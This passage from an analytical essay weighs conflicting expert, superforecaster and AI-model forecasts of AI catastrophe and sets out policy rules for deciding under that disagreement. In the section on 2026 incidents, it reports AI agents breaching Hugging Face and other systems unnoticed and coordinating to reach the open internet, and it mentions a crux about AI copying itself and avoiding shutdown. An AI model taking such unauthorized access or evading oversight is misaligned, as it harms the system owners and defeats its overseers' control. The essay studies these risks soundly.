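A planner might still apply the experts' 79% weight to the extinction forecasts, which would raise her linear pool of the two medians from 1.7% to 2.4%. The institute's finding that short-run accuracy was not associated with higher or lower risk forecasts gives her little reason to do so. However, its accuracy scores covered subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture, so they can't show whether the people who were more accurate about AI were also more worried.

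### The underestimates continued

Newer forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow forecasters, yet AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

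Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. So the group Amodei belongs to has forecast progress better than the people who put the chance of catastrophe far below his 25%. However, Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

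He also notes that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The sceptics in the 2023 project had expected businesses to adopt new systems slowly, so a sceptic can accept every surprise in mathematics and still say that her account of how AI changes the world has held up so far.

According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A Bayesian can't expect her next revision to be upwards, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that people are updating too little. But if all the errors have one cause, they amount to a single mistake, which even a good forecaster could make. Another explanation is that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI, where people who simply trusted the trend in computing power have done better.

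### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a more direct test because the institute can ask the same people the same question twice. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time it did so. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

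| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all raised their forecasts on average. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than a full level, compared with about 15% who raised theirs by more than a level.

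Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects them to agree in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median expert thinks AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

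Their forecasts of catastrophe are further apart. In its ninth survey, or wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI was to kill over a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' medians come from insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article.

| Catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

In the 2022 tournament, the medians for nearly the same event by 2100 were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' then and is about twice theirs now. But the two projects recruited different experts, so the narrower gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The superforecasters' median has hardly changed, even though AI progressed faster over those four years than they had expected.

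Panel members also gave forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert's forecast for 2100 would be 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. According to insider.gr, both groups' forecasts roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. The experts' forecast would then still be about twice the superforecasters', but the gap for 2100 would grow from 2.6 points to around five, much as happened with Ann and Ben after the first incident.

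The median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. But the superforecasters consider a global catastrophe less likely than the experts do. In their written reasons, some panel members said they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before the death toll reached that scale.

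Small changes in wording can produce much larger estimates. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 types of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so its experts could still agree completely with the panel's 5%. The researchers warned against adding up the 24 figures because the risks overlap.

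### The 2023 cruxes and the incidents of 2026

The highest-scoring crux from the 2023 project is still open: whether METR or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Events in 2026 bear on part of that question. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that the researchers running the test did not know. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) says that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

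A breach shows that agents can gain unauthorized access, but that isn't enough to settle the crux. Even if the crux resolved "yes", the two sides' forecasts might not move closer. For Blake and Yael, the typical pair in the previous section, the gap would widen from 22.7 to 30.3 points.

The sceptics' best crux was whether, by 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. That looks a long way off, since the median superforecaster on the newer panel puts the chance of a much broader event, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, at only 2.4%. An accepted solution to alignment would have reassured many in the concerned group, but there is little sign of one. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to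 manage its risks.

Each side has claimed recent events as support. Bengio said in February 2026 that there was now empirical evidence for several concerns that had been only theoretical a year earlier. By September, insider.gr was describing the summer as the moment when the fears of the "doomers", who predict disaster from AI, reached the wider public. Earlier, the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 model had encouraged people who doubted those predictions. In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, Lovely quotes one White House adviser who said that the doomers' predictions had been wrong and another who said that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

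Such statements don't include likelihoods, so nobody can tell how much the events should change anyone's forecast. A panel member who expected warning incidents to lead to protective rules would also have expected breaches, so the breaches alone give her little reason to revise her forecast. The response to them tests her view. The Harvard Gazette reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged a slowdown. She could count that response as a successful prediction, while Ann could say the same about the breaches.

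The panel finished its ninth survey on June 10, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the survey's catastrophe forecasts can't show how the summer's news changed anyone's mind. If the institute repeats the question, it could also ask panel members for their likelihoods.

### Asking AI models instead

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard takes the median forecast of the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability.

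At the launch, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the ensemble put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than double the human experts'. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for 2050, at 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest, at 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the middle two forecasts must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the models' forecasts were similar and Opus 5's was well below them.

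The models also make conditional forecasts. They predict the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimate how the risk would change if the score is higher or lower than expected. On September 10, their median prediction for the following March was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the ensemble's probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. These forecasts are more useful to a planner than a single probability, because they give her risk estimates for different scores in advance, and she will know the actual score by March.

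A conditional forecast doesn't tell her what would happen if she held the score down. High scores might come with fierce competition between companies or weak regulation, and those, rather than the scores, might make a catastrophe more likely. Astral Codex Ten uses elections as an example. Voters might elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins doesn't show that the opposition would harm it.

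AI forecasters have a good short-run record. The institute's tests suggest that the best model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, also argues that AI can no longer be dismissed as a forecaster, but compares its recent tournament successes to exhibition results. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody has yet shown that these skills extend to conditional or causal questions, the distant future or AI progress. The dashboard's forecasts of catastrophe require skill in most of these areas.

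Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives reasons not to use language models' forecast as a neutral starting point when a planner can't choose between Ann's prior and Ben's. He asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

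The models' answers vary far less than those of the people whose writing they were trained on. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat an average of what people have published, shaped by developers' training choices. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Agreement among 241 models is therefore not equivalent to agreement among 241 people who have each studied the matter.

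Suppose Ann and Ben publish their forecasts and an AI model repeats their average, 10.5%. If the planner treats the model as a third adviser with equal weight, her geometric pool rises from 4.8% to 6.2%. With a hundred such models, it rises to 10.3%, even though the models add no information to Ann's and Ben's forecasts.

The answer also depends on which models she uses. Kauk found higher risk estimates from expensive models, which are usually more capable. He estimated that a typical model's figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The dashboard's four models all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so training choices at two companies could affect all four.

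Some of the movement in these forecasts may be noise. On September 23, less than two weeks after the launch, Harford reported that the dashboard's forecast for 2050 had fallen from 6% to less than 5%. Kauk's models often gave different answers when he repeated a question, and averaging five runs made the answers much more consistent. A planner who reacted to each weekly change could be responding to random variation.

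### The objection that nobody can validate these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these probabilities should play no role in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), they argue that the probabilities don't come from a validated method.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that human extinction from AI has no set of comparable past cases, like the records of similar drivers that an insurer uses to estimate a driver's risk. Forecasters have looked to the extinction of animals and to the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no theory from which to calculate the risk, whereas astronomers partly have one for asteroid impacts. They are left with personal judgement, which can be no more than a guess.

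The 2023 project supports this part of their argument. Its two groups reasoned from different past cases, and after eight weeks of discussion they still had not agreed how to choose between those cases.

Their political argument is that a government should be able to justify a policy to the people it burdens. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, must explain to the businesses that would have used them why a speculative risk outweighs their loss. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

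One reply is that the objection applies equally to low forecasts. If no validated method supports a forecast of 20%, none supports 0.12% either, and a government that dismisses the danger also relies on a belief that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments need a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. But that is a claim about the burden of proof, and it doesn't show that the probability is low.

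A planner can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If a safeguard costs 2% of the loss it would prevent and she rejects it as too expensive, she acts as if the danger is less than 2% likely. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it. This is a strong argument against ignoring probabilities altogether, but it gives her no reason to trust a forecast of 5% over one of 0.5%.

Forecasters could also try to earn trust on questions that resolve sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he considers extremely valuable. Harford notes that people can observe smaller losses of money or life from AI, and that we might learn something about larger risks from them. But experts and superforecasters already give similar forecasts for smaller disasters. They disagree about how likely such disasters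 are to lead to a global catastrophe, and a good record of forecasting the smaller ones wouldn't settle that disagreement.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a measured risk, like an insurer's rate of car accidents. It is a weaker reason not to use them to find out where people disagree. On the panel, for example, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, yet gave catastrophe less than half the probability that experts gave it.

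### The shared learning assumptions against the evidence

| Assumption | Exchanges of argument, 2022 and 2023 | Events and surveys since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same evidence | Participants exchanged reasons and sources | Breaches became public, but developers see unreleased models first | Partly met |
| Everyone forecasts the same thing | Both sides used one definition but may have pictured a "yes" differently | Thresholds range from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity | Partly met |
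| Nobody rules out what others think possible | Even the lowest forecasts reported in 2023 were above zero | Some AI researchers answered 0% and others 100% | Partly met |
| Everyone agrees on the likelihoods | The same answer would raise some people's forecasts and lower others' | Some panel members expect warning events to bring protection | Not met |
| Everyone updates by Bayes' rule | Small changes could reflect careful updating or stubbornness | Forecasts of AI's impact rose, perhaps too slowly | Unknown |
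| Enough evidence arrives before the decision | The best crux should remove about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement | That crux may stay open until the end of 2030 | Not met |

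## Choosing a policy while the forecasts still differ

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before forecasters agree. A planner can often still choose sensibly, because a policy that is worthwhile if the risk is 3% is also worthwhile if it is 30%.

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100 if H is true. Ann and Ben accept both figures, so the safeguard is worth adopting for anyone who puts H above 2%. Ann, at 20%, expects a net gain of 18 from adopting it now. Ben, at 1%, expects a net loss of 1. With equal weights, the expected net gain is 8.5 under the linear pool and 2.8 under the geometric pool, so a planner using either would adopt the safeguard. But a planner who averages has to defend her weights, and Ben can fairly ask why Ann's 20% should count as much as his 1%. Several economists have proposed rules that keep the whole range of beliefs instead.

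### Requiring the same verdict under every belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, consider a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose. She treats every weighted average of their beliefs as reasonable. Policy x is then "belief-neutral superior" to policy y if

E_p[W(x)] ≥ E_p[W(y)] for every reasonable belief p,

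with a strict inequality for at least one of them. W is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and E_p is the expectation under p.

This criterion ranks not betting above Ann and Ben's bet, which loses 0.2 in total whatever happens. The no-betting test does not rank the bet above not betting, but it does not rank it below either, because it never ranks an option that everyone prefers below the alternative.

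The criterion doesn't rank the safeguard against doing nothing, because the expected gain ranges from −1 at Ben's probability to +18 at Ann's. Brunnermeier and colleagues give a similar case, in which two people bet on what a pillow contains and have to destroy it to find out. One thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, so he expects destroying it to benefit the public. The bet is worth losing the pillow under his belief but wasteful under the other person's.

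When the criterion can't identify an efficient or inefficient outcome, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in the market. That may be a reasonable default for a bet between investors, but here it means adopting Ben's policy. One adviser who forecast 1% would block the safeguard even if 99 others forecast 20%.

The criterion is more useful when people agree about the total risk and disagree only about who bears it. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who all know the average accident rate but expect the accidents to happen to other drivers. Each sees no need for a seat belt, but the planner can justify a seat-belt law using the average rate they all accept.

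AI laboratories might be in the same position. Suppose four of them agree that exactly one will have a serious accident next year, but each puts its own chance at 5%. A safeguard costs a laboratory 2 and prevents a loss of 20. Each laboratory expects to lose 1 by adopting it, so all four oppose a rule requiring it. But since they agree that one accident will happen, they should also agree that the four safeguards would together cost 8 and prevent a loss of 20. If the planner weighs the laboratories equally, she can impose the rule without deciding which of them is wrong about its own risk.

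### When advisers accept a range of probabilities

When each adviser accepts a range of probabilities, the planner can satisfy the full Pareto principle without ignoring anyone only if the ranges overlap. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, show which probabilities she may then use. If people's tastes are diverse enough and Pᵢ is the set of probabilities that person i considers plausible, the planner's own set P₀ must satisfy

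P₀ ⊆ the intersection of the sets Pᵢ of everyone with a positive weight.

In one example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The European Commission may then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

Such an overlap could settle whether to adopt the safeguard. If Ann accepted anything from 3% to 30% and Ben anything from 0.5% to 5%, their ranges would overlap from 3% to 5%. All of that overlap is above the 2% threshold, so the planner would adopt the safeguard, even though Ben's own range would leave him undecided.

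If the ranges don't overlap, the planner can use the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues, which respects unanimity only where tastes agree. With Ann at exactly 20% and Ben at exactly 1%, this principle allows the planner anything from 1% to 20%. If she keeps the whole range, she is in the same position as under the belief-neutral criterion.

She can then choose by deciding how cautious to be. Danan and colleagues value a policy f at

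V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of f)

where α is between zero and one, and the lowest and highest values are taken over P₀. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is between 1 and 20. With it, the loss is 2 for certain. The planner adopts it if α is above 1/19, or about 5%, so even slight caution is enough.

Danan and colleagues prove that any ranking that fills the gaps consistently and meets a mild continuity condition has this form, although α may vary by policy. A planner who always reaches a decision has therefore chosen some degree of caution, whether or not she states it.

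### Planning for the worst case

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, study a planner who is as cautious as possible. She values a policy by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in P₀, of E_p[u₀(f)]

where u₀ is her utility function. They assume this formula and then ask which utilities and beliefs should go into it. Two Pareto conditions turn out to be equivalent to making u₀ a weighted average of individual utilities and filling P₀ only with weighted averages of individual beliefs.

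*Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li, 2022) restates the conditions. The first condition closely resembles restricted Pareto, and the second resembles Pivato and Tchouante's principle for acts with two possible outcomes.

These two conditions don't determine whether to adopt the safeguard. The planner could meet both while using only probabilities from 1% to 1.5%. The worst expected loss without the safeguard would then be 1.5, which is less than the loss of 2 from adopting it, so adopting it would make no sense.

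Alon and Gayer's third condition removes that freedom. If anyone would rather bet on an event whose probability everyone agrees on than on some other event, the planner must prefer that bet too. Ben would rather bet on a roulette section covering 2% of the wheel than on H, so the planner's lowest probability for H must be below 2%. Ann would rather bet on a section covering 81% than on not-H, so the planner's lowest probability for not-H must be below 81%, which means the planner's highest probability for H must be above 19%. Repeating this with sections of other sizes shows that the planner must use the whole range from 1% to 20%. The worst case without the safeguard is then a loss of 20, so she adopts it.

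Li reaches the same result from a single axiom. The planner must prefer f to g if, for everyone, the outcome of f under any reasonable belief is better than the outcome of g under some particular reasonable belief. The safeguard meets this condition because its guaranteed loss of 2 is smaller than the loss of 20 that Ann expects without it.

Li justifies the worst-case formula partly by the need for caution in irreversible decisions. Pivato and Tchouante object that such theorems generally impose one attitude to ambiguity on society, as either an assumption or a conclusion. That attitude matters a great deal here because a worst-case planner would act as if Ann were certainly right and pay up to 20 for the safeguard, however many advisers agreed with Ben. Adding one adviser with a forecast of 50% would raise that limit to 50.

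Updating the range is simple. After the warning incident, it runs from 2.9% to 42.9%. The planner gets the same range whether she updates every weighted average of the priors or takes every weighted average of the updated beliefs, so she avoids the linear pool's problem with the order of pooling and updating. But new evidence can still make her choices inconsistent.

Suppose she can respond to an incident with an emergency shutdown, which causes a loss of 60 if H is false and prevents a loss of 100 if H is true. She plans before knowing whether an incident will happen.

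| Largest expected loss | Shut down after an incident | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Judged beforehand | 17.6 (at Ann's 20%) | 20 (at Ann's 20%) |
| Judged after the incident | 58.2 (at Ben's 2.9%) | 42.9 (at Ann's 42.9%) |

Before the incident, the decision-maker plans to shut down, but when it happens she carries on. Her plan changes because the worst case changes. Beforehand, Ann's belief is the worst case for both options. Afterwards, the worst case for a shutdown is that Ben is right and the shutdown was probably unnecessary. She would need to commit to the original plan or accept that she won't follow it.

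### Minimising regret

A planner who finds the worst-case rule too one-sided can use minimax regret. For each reasonable belief, she works out how far each policy falls short of the best one available. She then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest regret of policy f is

R(f) = the maximum, over all p in P₀, of [the best available expected utility under p − E_p[u₀(f)]]

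The largest regret from adopting the safeguard is 1, if Ben's probability is right, and the largest from rejecting it is 18, if Ann's is right, so the planner adopts it. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret also counts the cost of an unnecessary safeguard. The planner would reject this one if it cost more than 10.5, where the two regrets are equal. In a simple choice like this, the rule amounts to using the midpoint of the range of forecasts, which for two advisers is the equal-weight linear pool. With a hundred advisers, the rule would still depend only on the highest and lowest forecasts.

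The planner's choice can also depend on policies that nobody chooses. Suppose the safeguard costs 10. The planner then narrowly prefers it to doing nothing, because its largest regret is 9, compared with 10 for doing nothing. A minister then proposes a programme to speed up deployment. The programme gains 4 if H is false and loses 116 if H is true, so Ben expects it to gain 2.8 and Ann expects it to lose 20.

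| Policy | Regret at Ben's 1% | Regret at Ann's 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Do nothing | 2.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed up deployment | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The planner rejects the programme, but she now also drops the safeguard. Anyone who opposes a safeguard could exploit this by proposing something reckless.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends robust choice against objections of this sort, arguing that it inherently depends on context and can legitimately break the usual conditions for consistent choice. That may be true for one person making a decision alone, but in politics the people who draw up the list of options often have a stake in the result.

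### Which beliefs should count

All of these rules depend on which beliefs the planner admits. Under every one of them, she would adopt the original safeguard, which costs 2, if she admitted only probabilities above 2%, and reject it if she admitted only probabilities below 2%.

Brunnermeier and colleagues start with all the weighted averages of people's beliefs. They would let the planner exclude a belief she knows is wrong, or add others if she has reason to think the truth lies outside the range. Li suggests several other sources, including the scenarios that expert advisers consider consistent with hard evidence. For AI risk, that standard might not exclude much, because no hard evidence yet rules out either 20% or 0.12%.

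Including beliefs that nobody holds can also change the result. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart can each put 2 units of income into a joint project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in the first state, Bart 3 and Abigail nothing in the second, and 4 to each of them in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both want to invest. Their joint income would fall from 4 to 3 under any average of their beliefs, so a planner who weighs them equally would keep them out of the project. If the planner also includes the belief that all three states are equally likely, their expected joint income from the project under that belief is about 4.7, and the belief-neutral criterion no longer ranks investing against not investing.

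*Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a planner who worries that people's beliefs are misspecified. In Nakamura's procedure, the planner first combines the preferences that people hold without ambiguity and then selects a set of probabilities. Separating the steps lets her publish her reasons for admitting or excluding a belief. She should settle those reasons before she works out which policy they favour.

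### Acting if an incident happens

The planner has so far had to choose between adopting the safeguard now and never adopting it. She could also promise to adopt it if the warning incident E occurs. We assume for now that any loss comes later, so the safeguard works just as well if she adopts it after the incident.

After E, Ann puts H at 42.9% and Ben puts it at 2.9%. Both figures are above 2%, so both want the safeguard. They also both favor the plan before E. Ann sees a 12% chance that H is true and an incident occurs, in which case the plan prevents a loss of 100, and a 28% chance of having to pay 2. Her expected gain is therefore 12 − 0.56, or about 11.4. Ben's is 0.6 − 0.408, or about 0.2.

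| Expected gain | Ann | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt if E occurs | 11.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Adopt now | 18 | −1 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

The incident moves their forecasts further apart, but they can agree on an action as long as both forecasts are on the same side of its threshold. Both want the plan for the same reason, and it would benefit them at any shared probability above about 0.7%, so their agreement isn't spurious like the one behind their bet.

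The belief-neutral criterion now rules out never adopting the safeguard, because conditional adoption is better at every probability of H from 1% to 20%. The criterion can't settle the choice between the remaining two plans, which depends on whether H is more than 3.9% likely. A planner who uses the caution formula waits for an incident if her α is below about 15%, and otherwise adopts the safeguard now. The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour adopting it now.

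Ann still prefers to act at once, by about 6.6 units, because if H is true, there is a 40% chance that no incident occurs and the plan leaves everyone unprotected. She should accept the plan only if the realistic alternative is no safeguard at all. She has less reason to fear that Ben will back out than she did under the agreement about influence, because after an incident he expects to gain 0.9 from keeping his word. Ann, however, may want to reopen the deal after a quiet period, because she still gives H an 11.1% probability and expects to gain 9.1 from adopting the safeguard anyway.

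### When the loss can come first

The conditional plan is much less attractive if a catastrophe can arrive without warning. Suppose that, if H is true, there is a 50% chance of the loss coming before anyone can see an incident. Otherwise the probabilities are as before.

| Expected gain | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if E occurs, with warning always possible | 11.4 | 0.2 |
| Adopt if E occurs, with a 50% chance of no warning | 5.6 | −0.1 |
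| Adopt now | 18 | −1 |

Ann's gain from the plan halves because it protects her in fewer of the futures she fears. Ben stops supporting it. The chance of seeing an incident in time is now only 30% if H is true, compared with 20% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. An incident would raise Ben's probability of H only to 1.5%, and he would still think the safeguard too expensive.

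Ben withdraws his support once the chance of a loss without warning exceeds about a third. The compromise therefore fails exactly when Ann has most reason to object to waiting. Unless the planner can find a warning that comes sooner, she must then use one of the earlier rules to choose between adopting the safeguard now and doing without it.

### Choosing the trigger

For Ben to support this safeguard after a trigger, the trigger has to raise his probability of H from 1% to about 2%, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 2.02. If he thinks a fifth of quiet periods produce false reports, as in an earlier example, an unconfirmed report of an incident would have a ratio of 1.9, just short of the threshold. An agreement that required investigators to confirm the incident would keep his support.

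A good trigger should also be likely to occur if the danger is real. Suppose the planner replaces the incident with a laboratory test that gives a warning 90% of the time if H is true and 30% of the time if H is false. The likelihood ratio is still 3, but the test is more likely than the incident to trigger the plan when H is true. Ann's expected gain from the plan rises from 11.4 to 17.2 and Ben's from 0.19 to 0.29. For Ann, this is almost as good as acting at once. If the test can also give its warning before a catastrophe is possible, it solves much of the problem of a sudden loss.

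Laboratories may try to keep a trigger from being met. If they hid half of all incidents, whether or not H was true, a confirmed incident would be equally strong evidence but half as common, so Ann's and Ben's gains from the original plan would both halve. They would still agree on the plan, but it would protect them less, so inspections would be worth paying for. Ben would contribute very little, however, because the whole plan is worth only 0.2 to him.

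The 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests how a real trigger could help both sides agree. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.12% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be far above 1% with or without the finding. Both sides could therefore support a plan to adopt a safeguard only after this finding, if the safeguard costs between 0.12% and 1% of the loss it prevents. The sceptic would reject that safeguard today but accept it after the finding.

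The same finding would not persuade that sceptic to support a safeguard with a 2% threshold, and it would hardly change the forecast of Blake, the sceptic in the typical pair. Blake and Yael would need a different trigger for almost any safeguard they disagree about now.
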